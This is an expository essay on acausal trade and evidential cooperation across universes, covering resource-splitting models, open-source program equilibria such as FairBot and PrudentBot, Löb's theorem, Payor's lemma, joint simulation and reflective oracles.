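Idealisation also makes it easy to cheat without noticing. A mother might decide that everyone would put her son first if they knew him as well as she does. In the same way, A might decide that music-lovers would prefer forests if they spent enough time in them, and so keep all 100 units while believing it is cooperating.

Oesterheld considers it possible that most partners are AI systems or whole-brain emulations (software copies of biological brains) rather than evolved creatures. Emulations would start with evolved values, although living as software might change them. AI systems could have goals that no evolved creature has held, because their makers may struggle to give them the intended ones.

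The partners' resources matter as well as their numbers. Civilisations that destroy themselves early or never leave their home planet have little to offer, so Oesterheld gives their values less weight. He expects many long-lasting civilisations to build superintelligent AI. A's evidence about values may therefore be weakest for the partners with the most to offer.

### Acting without knowing

*Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that ignorance of aliens is no obstacle to ECL (formerly multiverse-wide superrationality, or MSR), because people can treat the values they find on Earth as a sample. Just as a television channel picked at random probably resembles some other channels, our world probably resembles some other worlds. This supports the claim that some partners have familiar values, but not that most do.

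However, the argument may work even if most partners are unlike us. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* points out that if we help the value systems we know best, that is evidence that very alien civilisations will help the ones they know best. Each value system can then get help from agents who understand it. But if correlated agents mostly share one's own values, as Buhler and DiGiovanni fear, A's choice will be little evidence of what most of these helpers will do.

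The same post sets out a rough procedure for humans. They list the value systems on Earth, weight them by how many influential people hold them and take ECL seriously, and adjust the weights to remove the effects of historical accidents. They then ask what each group most wants done, avoid projects that harm the others, and choose the work they are best placed to do. Including more value systems isn't always better, because each addition leaves less attention for the rest, and it takes far more effort to work out how to help three hundred than three.

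*Commenting on MSR, Part 2* warns against "superrationalizing", in which people believe they are following one rule but are really following another. Suppose someone with popular values decides that supporting whatever most people want is good enough. She may expect others to be equally careless, which would suit her. But she accepts this rule only because her values are popular. People with rare values have no such reason to accept it, so her choice is poor evidence of what they will choose.

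Oesterheld offers several other rules for acting under ignorance:

- *Serve widely shared values.* Concern for suffering and fairness is easier to satisfy from a distance than loyalty or respect for authority, because a partner who reveres its own rulers gains nothing if A's people revere theirs. Even fairness is only partly shared, since a progressive may find inequality unfair and a libertarian may find redistribution unfair. Different value systems also agree more about which futures to avoid, such as those with war and premature death, than about which to create.
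- *Don't pull against other cooperators.* If A campaigns to make its society care more about forests at the expense of music, that is evidence that music-lovers elsewhere are campaigning for the opposite. The two efforts then largely offset each other.
- *Promote reflection.* Agents who are unsure of their own values could gain if others thought harder about ethics. But many people support moral debate because they expect to win it, and debate can also make opinions more extreme.
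- *Promote ordinary cooperation.* Suppose two groups on Earth are in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and both groups' values are equally common elsewhere. An outsider who accepts ECL adds up the payoffs, which come to 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. She therefore has a reason to encourage each side to cooperate, even if she cares about neither side's goals.
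- *Leave the details to better-informed successors.* A can fund research or help to ensure that later decision-makers, including AI systems, understand the argument. This requires no knowledge of anyone's values today. Successors who discovered that there were no partners could also stop spending resources on them.

The last rule can go wrong in the fewest ways, but it only postpones the problem. A's successors must eventually learn what their partners want and, like A, must avoid learning what those partners have chosen.

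### Whether opposed demands cancel

A more serious objection is that there are too many possible partners to model, and they want incompatible things. For every partner who would reward A for making music, A can imagine another who would reward it for keeping its universe silent. Pascal's wager faces a similar problem. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and critics reply that a rival god might punish that belief. If A has no reason to think one partner more likely than another, their demands seem to cancel out, and A should simply plant forests.

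The number of different wants is less of a problem than it seems. Suppose there are a thousand wants, equally many agents hold each one, and all the agents choose alike. Each spends half its resources on its own want and half on another picked at random. About one agent in a thousand picks forests, and one in a thousand is a forest-lover, so there is on average one gift of forests for each forest-lover. A's expected total is therefore 14.1, the same as if it had traded with B.

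This works only if the agents pick wants that someone holds. If nine in ten guesses are things nobody wants, A can expect only a tenth as many forests in return, and its best gift falls from 50 units to one. The agents therefore need a reasonably accurate list of the wants that exist, but they don't need to model each other individually.

Opposed wants are more damaging because a wrong guess does harm. Suppose A and B are certain to choose alike, but A doesn't know whether B loves music or hates it, and B doesn't know whether A loves forests or hates them. Each acts on its best guess, which is right with probability m. A right guess with x units is worth √x to the recipient, and a wrong one costs the recipient √x. The earlier formula for A's expected gain under a weak correlation then applies again, with 2m − 1 in place of r:

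√(100 − x) − 10 + (2m − 1)√x.

| Chance that a guess is right (m) | Best gift, out of 100 units | Gain at the best gift | Gain from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −2.93 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.002 | −2.79 |
| 60% | 3.8 | 0.20 | −1.51 |
| 75% | 20 | 1.18 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 50 | 4.14 | 4.14 |

At equal weights, the demands cancel and A should give nothing. When m is 51%, A should give only a twenty-fifth of a unit. An even split becomes worthwhile only when m exceeds about 71%. In Pascal's wager, the slightest imbalance between rival gods could determine the choice because the rewards are infinite. With finite gains, a slight imbalance justifies only a very small gift, and the effort of working out which demand has more weight could easily exceed A's gain.

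Cancellation fails when opposed partners also share some values. Suppose each party can make a safer gift, worth 30% as much as a correctly guessed one to any kind of partner. A's best gift is then about 8 units and its expected gain is 0.44, more than 200 times the gain from a guess that is right 51% of the time. This is the best argument for Oesterheld's advice to serve widely shared values. But A probably holds many of those values too, and would have served them to some extent without trade.

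Cancellation also fails when a want is much more common than its opposite. Evolution doesn't produce every possible mind equally often, whereas anyone can invent a god to reward or punish any belief. It probably produces far more creatures that want to avoid pain than creatures that seek it. But many people like a given nation, religion or political movement, and many others dislike it. Oesterheld notes that a compromise among all cooperators might therefore give them no positive value, so the cancellation objection is a good reason to ignore them.

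He also replies to people who would serve only their own values because they are unsure about everyone else's. He argues that they don't know how common their own values are either, and that the variety of values on Earth suggests others are about as common. This is a fair answer to someone who treats their own values as the safe choice for a compromise, but A can't use it to decide whether to make music or keep quiet.

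AI partners with unusual goals raise a different problem, because evolution offers little guidance about which of the countless possible goals they have. Most of A's guesses may therefore be things that nobody wants. The partners' demands don't cancel the way music and silence do. An AI system that wants paperclips and one that wants staples compete for the same metal, but neither need object to the other's product itself.

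## Predicting the other party by simulation

Suppose A knows that B exists and wants music. A must still predict whether B will split its resources, and the most direct way is to simulate B's reasoning. But B's decision depends on what B expects A to do. A's simulation of B must therefore include B's simulation of A, which includes A's simulation of B, and so on.

If programs A and B each run the other to the end before choosing, they enter an endless regress and neither halts, however fast the computers are. Neither can finish unless the other does. If both finished, A's run would take more steps than B's, because it contains the whole of B's run and at least one further step. By the same reasoning, B's run would take more steps than A's, which is a contradiction.

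### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have found ways to avoid the regress when each player writes a program to play on their behalf. Each program can read the other's source code before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had already described the simplest example, a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. There is no regress because it only compares the two programs' text and never runs the other program. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and if one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects.

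This equilibrium is very brittle, because one extra space in one of the programs would make both defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of two communities that write slightly different versions of the program and so fail to cooperate. A and B, who don't share a programming language, would almost certainly fail too.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a more robust program, now known as ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. Oesterheld compares it to tit-for-tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round.

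If A and B both use this program, A's program either splits at once or runs B's, which either splits at once or runs A's, and so on. The chance that the chain continues beyond n programs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 1/ε programs on average. The last program in the chain splits, and each earlier program copies the choice of the one it ran, so A and B both split.

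Cheating doesn't pay if ε is small enough. Suppose B uses ε-grounded FairBot and A's program splits with probability c. B then splits with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and A expects

10 − 2.93c + 7.07(ε + (1 − ε)c).

Raising c increases this total when 7.07(1 − ε) > 2.93, or equivalently when ε is below 2 − √2, about 0.586. Since 1 − ε takes the place of p − q in the evidential reasoner's calculation, it must exceed the same threshold of 0.414. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) gives the corresponding limit on ε as 2/3 for a dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The same paper proves that ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with several programs that search for proofs about their opponents.

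The choice of ε is a compromise. The table shows what happens when A uses ε-grounded FairBot against a partner who always keeps everything. A partner who splits would get 14.14.

| ε | Average length of the chain between two FairBots | Payoff to a partner who always keeps | A's expected loss to that partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 programs | 10.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 10 programs | 10.71 | 0.29 |
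| 0.5 | 2 programs | 13.54 | 1.46 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 programs | 14.24 | 1.76 |

The program deters cheats and loses little to them when ε is small, but it then needs a lot of computing. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a post on a rationality forum, mentions long running times as a weakness of the program. According to *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), studies of mutual simulation typically assume that simulating is free, but it might not be for A and B. If each uses s of its 100 units on computing and splits the rest evenly, each gets √(2(100 − s)), which is more than 10 only if s is below 50. With ε at 0.01, each program in the chain would then have to use less than about half a unit.

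Larger groups make the problem worse. A program that simulates two others, each with probability 1 − ε, starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and each of those can start more. When ε is below one half, this average exceeds one, so the number of simulations tends to grow and may never stop growing. Cooper and colleagues solve this with programs that draw a random depth and then simulate all the others at smaller depths. Even these programs have an infinite expected running time for small ε unless they store and reuse their results.

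Cooper and colleagues also find that if all the programs can read the same random numbers, they can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Without shared random numbers, which A and B would lack, simulation can't sustain all such outcomes in every game. But it can when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act, as it is for A and B.

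### Simulations that both parties watch

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) replaces the two separate simulations with a single one. Before acting, two AI agents watch a device simulate them both in the same dilemma. This doesn't help if the simulated agents have no device of their own, because agents who have watched a simulation then know they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do, so they defect.

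In the recursive version, the simulated agents also have a device, as do the agents in their simulation, and so on. Each attempt to start a simulation has a small chance of failing, say 1%, so the nesting eventually stops. The agents at the deepest level act first, without seeing a simulation. The agents one level up see those actions and then act, and this continues up to the real agents, whose actions alone determine the payoffs. An agent can count the simulations below it but cannot tell whether there are any above it.

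Suppose A and B each split unless they have seen someone keep everything in a simulation. If A is real, it gains 2.93 by keeping everything. If A is simulated, everyone above will see it keep everything and do the same, so the real A loses 4.14. With a 1% failure rate, the chance that an agent about to act is real is also 1%. Keeping everything therefore has an expected gain of 0.03 and an expected loss of 4.10. As with ε-grounded FairBot, splitting is better as long as the failure rate is below 0.586.

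Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to one repeated for an unknown number of rounds, with the deepest simulation as the first round. It therefore has the same drawbacks as a repeated game. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are unfair arrangements, such as one agent having to accept the other's defection whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. A known upper limit on the number of simulations would prevent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent who had seen the maximum number would know it was real and defect. Agents who had seen one fewer would then have no reason to cooperate, since the real agents would defect anyway, and the same reasoning applies to every smaller number.

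In a joint simulation, an agent cooperates because the real players may be watching and will respond to what they see. Hofstadter's superrational player instead cooperates because its choice is linked to the other player's, even though neither observes the other. As Kovarik and colleagues point out, the simulated agent's reason doesn't require taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so a causal reasoner can accept it if it cares about what happens to its real counterpart.

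But the simulation must be indistinguishable from reality, because if A could recognise a simulation, it could split its resources there and keep everything in reality. Kovarik and colleagues are confident that this is possible in simple cases. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each give a trusted third party a program that decides how much to donate to a charity. The programs see only a list of numbers from earlier simulations, so neither can tell whether its own output will move real money. Programs with access to their owners' online bank accounts would be much harder to fool, because someone would have to build convincing replicas of the banking systems. A lives in a whole universe and could carry out experiments that B never thought to simulate.

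### Predicting a partner whose code is missing

In all these models, someone supplies the other party's code, or at least a device that already has it, but in acausal trade nobody can send A a copy of B. This may be the most serious objection to using simulation for acausal trade, and recent work makes it more precise.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that receive a belief about their opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of possible programs with a probability for each, and it may depend on which program the opponent really is. One of their programs tests each program on the list, adds up the probabilities of those it can show will cooperate, and cooperates if the sum reaches a set threshold. Unlike its counterpart with full access to the code, this program can be exploited,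 because the real opponent may not be one of the programs that passed the test. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more accurate information made more cooperation possible.

They also prove a discouraging theorem about games in which each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but leaves the opponent's belief unchanged. If the players don't randomise between programs, the possible outcomes are exactly those of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. A and B seem to be in this position, because nothing A changes about itself can affect anything in B's universe, including B's beliefs.

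However, the theorem uses Nash equilibrium, which holds B's program fixed while A considers changing its own, and evidential reasoners refuse to hold it fixed. They can add that a capable B is likely to have worked out, without any contact, what minds like A do. This reply is sound, but it again requires a real correlation between A's choice and B's. Simulation can strengthen that correlation by helping B predict minds like A more accurately, but it can't create one for an agent whose choices B cannot anticipate.

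### Sampling hypothetical partners

A has only its beliefs about which minds exist, not B's code. It could pick a possible mind at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each mind is to exist, then simulate that mind and copy its choice. The simulated mind would do the same with its own beliefs, so A would also have to work out what that mind believes about minds like A. As in ε-grounded FairBot, each mind would have a small probability ε of giving without simulating anyone, so the chain of simulations would eventually end.

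This chain is much more fragile than one between two known programs. Suppose that a share f of the minds in everyone's samples follow this rule and the rest never give. A mind that follows the rule gives with probability c, where

c = ε + (1 − ε)fc, and so c = ε/(1 − (1 − ε)f).

If ε is 0.01 and only one mind in a hundred never gives, the others give about half the time. If one in ten never gives, the others give only 9% of the time, because a long chain will probably reach a mind that refuses, and every mind above it copies the refusal. Increasing ε to 0.5 raises the figure to 91%, but much of that giving would occur whatever the sampled minds did, so an ε this high provides little protection against cheats.

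A could instead simulate many minds and give if most of them do, much like the program that tests a list. A few refusals would then not stop A from giving, but A would need far more computation. If each mind simulates 100 others, the third level of simulation contains a million minds. A could reuse stored results when the same minds recur, but those results might not apply if its simulations each have slightly different beliefs. A could also use crude models instead of whole minds, but these might leave out whatever made the real minds refuse.

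### Why both parties cannot wait

A might try to avoid the regress by waiting until B has settled on a choice. The two universes share no clock, so B settling "first" can only mean that B's decision does not depend on a prediction of A's. If B has settled on giving, or on keeping everything, regardless of what A does, A gains nothing by giving. A trade is possible only if B has settled on a condition, such as giving if A gives, and A can predict how B will judge whether A has met that condition.

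If each party waits for the other to settle first, the regress returns. One of them must settle something by reasoning that doesn't depend on the other. The two FairBots escape the regress by chance, because eventually a program in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent.

Another possibility is for one party to commit early, while its mind is still small enough for the other to simulate. Suppose the young B commits to giving if A gives, and later grows into a mind far too large for A to simulate. A can simulate the young B and then give, and the grown B, with its greater resources, can work out whether A gave. But A must also be able to predict that B will keep its commitment. Young minds may make foolish commitments, so B should commit to as little as possible at that stage.

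### Consulting a shared contract

The parties might avoid modelling each other's minds by consulting a *contract*, a small computation that each allows to control some of its resources. The contract's output, like the answer to Hofstadter's division problem, doesn't depend on who runs it. It might direct each follower to spend 20 units on what other followers want. Laws and moral rules work similarly, since each governs a narrow part of many people's behaviour in the same way. People can teach each other these rules, but A and B would have to find the same contract independently, perhaps by looking for the simplest contracts that many kinds of mind could use.

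The contract has to account for its possible followers, but only in general terms. It may matter that there are many of them and that they want different things, but the details of any one follower do not matter. The contract also has to choose its instructions for all followers in advance, without favouring the situation of whichever one is running it. A could give a little control to each of many plausible contracts instead of committing to one. Each contract would then have fewer resources, and A would gain nothing from those that nobody else had found.

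A sceptic can still ask how A knows that B, a vast and complicated mind, will follow the contract. Advocates of the proposal answer that A does not have to find this out, because estimating the number of followers is part of the contract. This does not solve the problem, because although the contract gives the same instructions in both universes, A decides whether to obey them in one and B decides in the other. A therefore has a reason to obey only if its obedience is good enough evidence that B obeys too. The proposal makes prediction easier by reducing it to the single question of whether B obeys, but the answer may still depend on everything else in B's mind.

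## Predicting the other party by proof

A programmer can know a program's output without running it by seeing that every path through it ends in the same line. Similarly, A could examine B's reasoning and try to prove that B splits. The regress could still arise, because B may be trying to prove something about A, whose choice depends on what A can prove about B. But a theorem of mathematical logic shows that both attempts can succeed.

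### Löb's theorem

The standard setting is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and logicians can encode any string as a number. PA can therefore express claims about what a program outputs and about what PA itself can prove. The notation □X means "PA has a proof of X".

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X itself. PA therefore cannot prove □X → X for every statement X, even though the formula means only that a proof of X guarantees X. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If PA could prove that a proof of the hypothesis would guarantee its truth, PA would also prove the hypothesis, even if it were false.

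The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence S, constructed to be equivalent to "if PA proves S, then X". Suppose PA proved S. PA could check that proof and so also prove that S is provable, and the two results together would give a proof of X. By assumption, a proof of X guarantees X, so X would be true. So if PA proves S, then X, which is equivalent to S. PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves S. It can then prove that S is provable, and X follows.

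### Why two FairBots cooperate

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) applied the theorem to programs that read each other's code. Their FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. They credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that two FairBots cooperate.

Suppose A and B both use FairBot. Let a be "A splits" and b be "B splits".

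1. From A's code, PA proves □b → a. From B's code, it proves □a → b.
2. A proof of "a and b" would contain a proof of a and a proof of b.
3. By the first two steps, PA proves that if "a and b" is provable, then a and b are both true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "a and b".
5. Both programs find the proofs they need, so both split and get 14.1.

As long as PA proves only truths, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it splits only after proving that its partner does. Two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and still split with each other. They can even use formal systems that contradict each other, if both systems can prove every theorem of some common system where Löb's argument works.

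Two FairBots cooperate, even though both would defect if neither found a proof, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, examined a program called CUPOD, which instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. CUPOD looks more generous than FairBot and never exploits the other program, yet two CUPODs defect against each other if they can search through long enough proofs. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

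These results surprise most people. Critch and colleagues put the FairBot question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% guessed that the two programs would defect.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a simpler result, with a six-line proof, that can replace Löb's theorem here. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains it with a group of people, where x means "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is *trustworthy* if □x → x, meaning that if there is a proof that everyone will cooperate, they do. The lemma is that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. So if a proof that the group is trustworthy is enough to make everyone in it cooperate, they will cooperate.

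| | PA proves | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy | Logic alone |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If cooperation is provable, so is trustworthiness | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | If trustworthiness is provable, everyone cooperates | Assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | The group is trustworthy | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | The group is provably trustworthy | Line 4 |
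| 6 | x | Everyone cooperates | Lines 3 and 5 |

This proof uses only ordinary logic and two facts about provability, and it needs no self-referential sentence. If PA proves a statement, PA also proves that the statement is provable, and a proof of "if X then Y" combines with a proof of X to give a proof of Y. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* extends the result to groups whose members use different proof systems, and estimates that the argument is about a third as long as one that first proves Löb's theorem.

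Under this rule, A splits if it can prove □x → x, where x is "A and B both split". The discussion of that post raises the possible loophole that □x → x is also true if x has no proof, so A would split if it could prove that x is unprovable. With unlimited searches this never happens, because PA, if consistent, cannot prove that any statement is unprovable. But PA can prove that a statement has no proof *below a given length*, if only by checking every candidate. A version with limited searches could therefore split with a partner who keeps everything, unless its designer chose the limits carefully.

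Payor's lemma might also help agents who are unsure about each other, since Löb's theorem fails in some theories that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* argues that a probabilistic version of the lemma holds, but *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page last edited in May 2026, still describes this as only a possibility.

### PrudentBot and the unconditional giver

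If B splits no matter what A does, FairBot splits too and gets 14.1, although A could have had 17.1 by keeping everything. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if the other program passes two tests:

- PA proves that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the other program defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass the two tests, and the argument from Löb's theorem then leads to mutual cooperation.

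PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when it fails to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that it has no proof of this false statement, but PA+1 can. Barasz and colleagues also show that a program cannot cooperate with FairBot while defecting against unconditional cooperators if it considers only what it can prove about its opponent's move against itself. It also needs some test involving a third program.

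Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of a generous partner with the example of a cold virus, which could mutate into something that puts its host in hospital but almost never does. With suitable payoffs, the virus is "cooperating" in a prisoner's dilemma, yet no patient feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. Similarly, some process in B's universe might produce forests regardless of what anyone does, and A gains nothing by rewarding it. The example is less persuasive when B gives out of kindness, because A may then have a moral reason, separate from the trade, to give something back.

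PrudentBot is not the best program against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot. More generally, for any two programs in this family that behave differently, a third cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues doubt that programs like TrollBot would arise naturally, but they have no proof that PrudentBot is the best response to the programs that would.

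### Reasoners with limited resources

FairBot and PrudentBot may search through proofs of any length, which no real agent could do. Andrew Critch analysed a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters. His *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which became a journal article in 2019, proves that two such programs cooperate whenever k is above some threshold. The proof they need must mention k, but writing k takes only about log k characters. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit and eventually fits within it.

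The two programs need not be identical or have the same limit on proof length. Critch calls a program *fair* if it cooperates whenever a short enough proof exists that the other program cooperates with it. The limit is higher when the other program is longer. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other if their limits are high enough.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the size of the threshold as an open problem. Searching every string in alphabetical order would also take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But as Critch and colleagues point out, the programs would finish in a fraction of a second if the first string they tried was the proof that they cooperate. Two traders who both know Löb's theorem would have good reason to try that proof first.

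Critch and colleagues also show that a program can cooperate on weaker grounds than FairBot requires. One program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other cooperates", and it achieves mutual cooperation with both a copy of itself and FairBot. Another cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two copies of this program meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or 80% when q is 0.9. A therefore does not need to prove exactly what B will do, but it still needs a proof about the probabilities.

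Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues have since solved this for one proof system, using a symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves, and since no opponent can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. In the two-universe example, CUPOD would get 7.1 and FairBot 17.1. An agent that cooperates by default can thus lose to one that would have cooperated with a more demanding partner.

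PrudentBot is harder to adapt to limited resources. In 2022, Critch and colleagues left open whether a bounded version exists. PrudentBot must prove that its partner's search for a proof fails, and Duclaux and colleagues show that when a search through proofs of up to k characters fails, the failure can't always be proved within k characters. In some cases, whether a short enough proof exists depends on an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs. A may therefore find it easier to confirm that B will return a gift than that B would have refused someone who gave nothing.

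### Beliefs that contain each other

A could instead assign a probability to each hypothesis about B and update these probabilities as evidence comes in. To learn the truth this way, A must give the true hypothesis a nonzero probability at the start, which researchers call a *grain of truth*. This is difficult when B is the same kind of reasoner as A, because a reasoner usually has to be more powerful than anything its hypotheses describe, and A and B cannot each be more powerful than the other.

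Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved this problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) with *reflective oracles*. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "is this program more than 50% likely to output 1?", even about programs that consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly 50%, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program asks this question about itself and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program is exactly 50% likely to output 1 and there is no contradiction.

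With such an oracle, A and B can each be among the other's hypotheses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the oracle can compute the best policy for an agent with these beliefs, so other agents' hypotheses can include that policy. But no ordinary program can implement the oracle. At best, a program can keep revising its answers until they settle, with no way to tell when they have. Leike and colleagues also warn that an agent with a grain of truth may still not learn to act well, and A is at a further disadvantage because it never observes B. Even with perfect predictions of each other, A and B would both keep everything if they were causal reasoners.

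*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a related oracle for embedded agents, which are part of the universe they predict. Their hypotheses include universes with other agents that use the same predictor. An embedded agent unsure of its own next action could treat that action as evidence about these other agents, much as ECL requires. A would still have to estimate how strong this evidence is.

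For agents without an oracle, Levine describes *logical induction*, which treats each mathematical statement as a stock whose price is its probability. The prices must be set so that no trader with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profits. This would let A become more confident that a particular program cooperates before finding a proof, but A would still need to know which program to consider.

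### What an agent in another universe could satisfy

| Method | Access to the other party | Computing power | What the parties share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and PrudentBot | Exact code | Unlimited | A common core of arithmetic |
| Payor's lemma | Enough to prove how the group decides | Unlimited in the basic version | Basic rules of proof |
| Bounded FairBot | Exact code | Finite, above an unknown threshold | Arithmetic and a way to measure proofs |
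| Reflective oracles | A place among the hypotheses | More than any computer has | An oracle that covers them both |

Shared logic is the easiest condition to satisfy. Critch and colleagues argue that their results require only a few abilities, such as representing numbers and programs, deriving beliefs from other beliefs, and reasoning about how much computation those derivations take. Any highly general reasoner could have these abilities, whatever universe it lives in. A large civilisation might also have enough computing power for the bounded programs, if the threshold is modest.

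Access to code is a much bigger obstacle. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setting, and they decline to conclude that rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot dilemma. In the experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs that required certainty about their opponent reached full cooperation only when they could identify it exactly. Programs that required only a probability of one half could do so with a signal that removed as little as 7% or 14% of their uncertainty, depending on the kind of signal. But these programs started with a complete list of eight possible opponents, which A does not have.

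A can still prove things about kinds of partner. For example, A can show that if both parties use FairBot and have each other's code, both will split. But A cannot prove that B uses FairBot and has an accurate model of A. If B's choice is otherwise unrelated to A's, an even split is worthwhile only if A's credence that both conditions hold exceeds the usual threshold of 0.414.

FairBot doesn't cooperate with opponents whose code is too complicated to analyse, even if they would have cooperated. A might therefore keep its trading rule simple and separate from the rest of its mind. As with a shared contract, this helps only if B has some reason to expect that minds like A follow the rule.

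## What the parties gain, and which values gain most

Even a perfectly predictable partner is worth trading with only if each side can give the other more value than it gives up. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, describes the gains as "getting more of what we value instantiated". Each party measures these gains by its own values, so if A values forests but not music, A counts only the forests.

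### Where the gains come from

People trade goods and services because they have different resources, tastes or needs. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes another kind of trade, in which people with different moral views make an exchange that each thinks improves the world. Acausal trade has to be more like this, because nothing A owns can reach B. If A pays for music, for example, B never hears it and benefits only because it cares whether the music exists.

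Between parties with such values, the simplest source of gain is diminishing returns. A's hundredth unit adds only 0.05 to the value of its forests, but the same unit used for music would be worth 1 to B. An agent that has served only its own goals can therefore start helping others while giving up almost nothing, which Treutlein calls "marginal charity", a term borrowed from Robin Hanson. The net gain from each further unit shrinks as A gives more, and at 50 units the next unit is worth as much in forests as in music. If the helper's losses rise steeply from the start, there is almost nothing to gain.

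The parties may also have different resources. Suppose A's universe is vast but will end soon, while B's is small but will last for ages. A wants ancient forests, which need time, and B wants as many orchestras as possible playing at once, which need space. If a unit of resources produces four times as much of either good in the universe that suits it, each party can produce only what the other wants, and both end up with 400 units of what they want instead of 100. Both gain even without diminishing returns.

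Differences in ability can produce the same kind of gain or remove it. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples, each of whom becomes more efficient with practice. If x units of steel produced x² of value, and each ruler split 100 units evenly between the two products, each would get 5,000 instead of 10,000, so each should stick to their own product. Agents also tend to understand their own goals best, but Oesterheld doubts that this rules out much trade, because money and influence are useful for almost any goal. Specialising can even help when several agents each want knowledge, happiness and technology, since each can concentrate on one of the three.

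Finally, one object may satisfy both agents' goals. *Acausal Trade* gives the example of an agent who likes staples and another who likes green objects. Both make green staples, and neither gives up much. An agent who likes blue objects could make a similar deal with the agent who likes staples, but not with the one who likes green objects.

### Oesterheld's rule for agents in the same position

Oesterheld derives a simple rule for a large group of agents in identical positions. Suppose n agents are certain to choose alike, and each wants something the others don't care about. Each can produce either a benefit b_self for its own goal or a benefit b_other for each of k agents picked at random from the group.

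If everyone helps others, each of the n agents has a k/n chance of picking A. A therefore expects n × (k/n) × b_other, which is k × b_other. If everyone serves their own goals, A gets b_self. A should help others when

k × b_other > b_self.

The size of the group cancels out. When k is 1, A should help a stranger whenever the stranger would gain more than A gives up, so A's own goal gets no priority. An even split in the two-universe example meets this condition, since B gains 7.07 and A gives up 2.93. The number of agents who would never cooperate doesn't matter either, as long as A helps only those who would.

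This demanding conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that the agents' benefits can be measured on a common scale, their positions are the same, and their choices match perfectly. If A's helping raises every other agent's chance of helping by only r, A should compare r × k × b_other with b_self. For example, giving up 6 to provide ten agents with a benefit of 1 each is worthwhile when r is 1, since 10 is more than 6, but not when r is 0.5, since 5 is less than 6.

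### When the partner is uncertain

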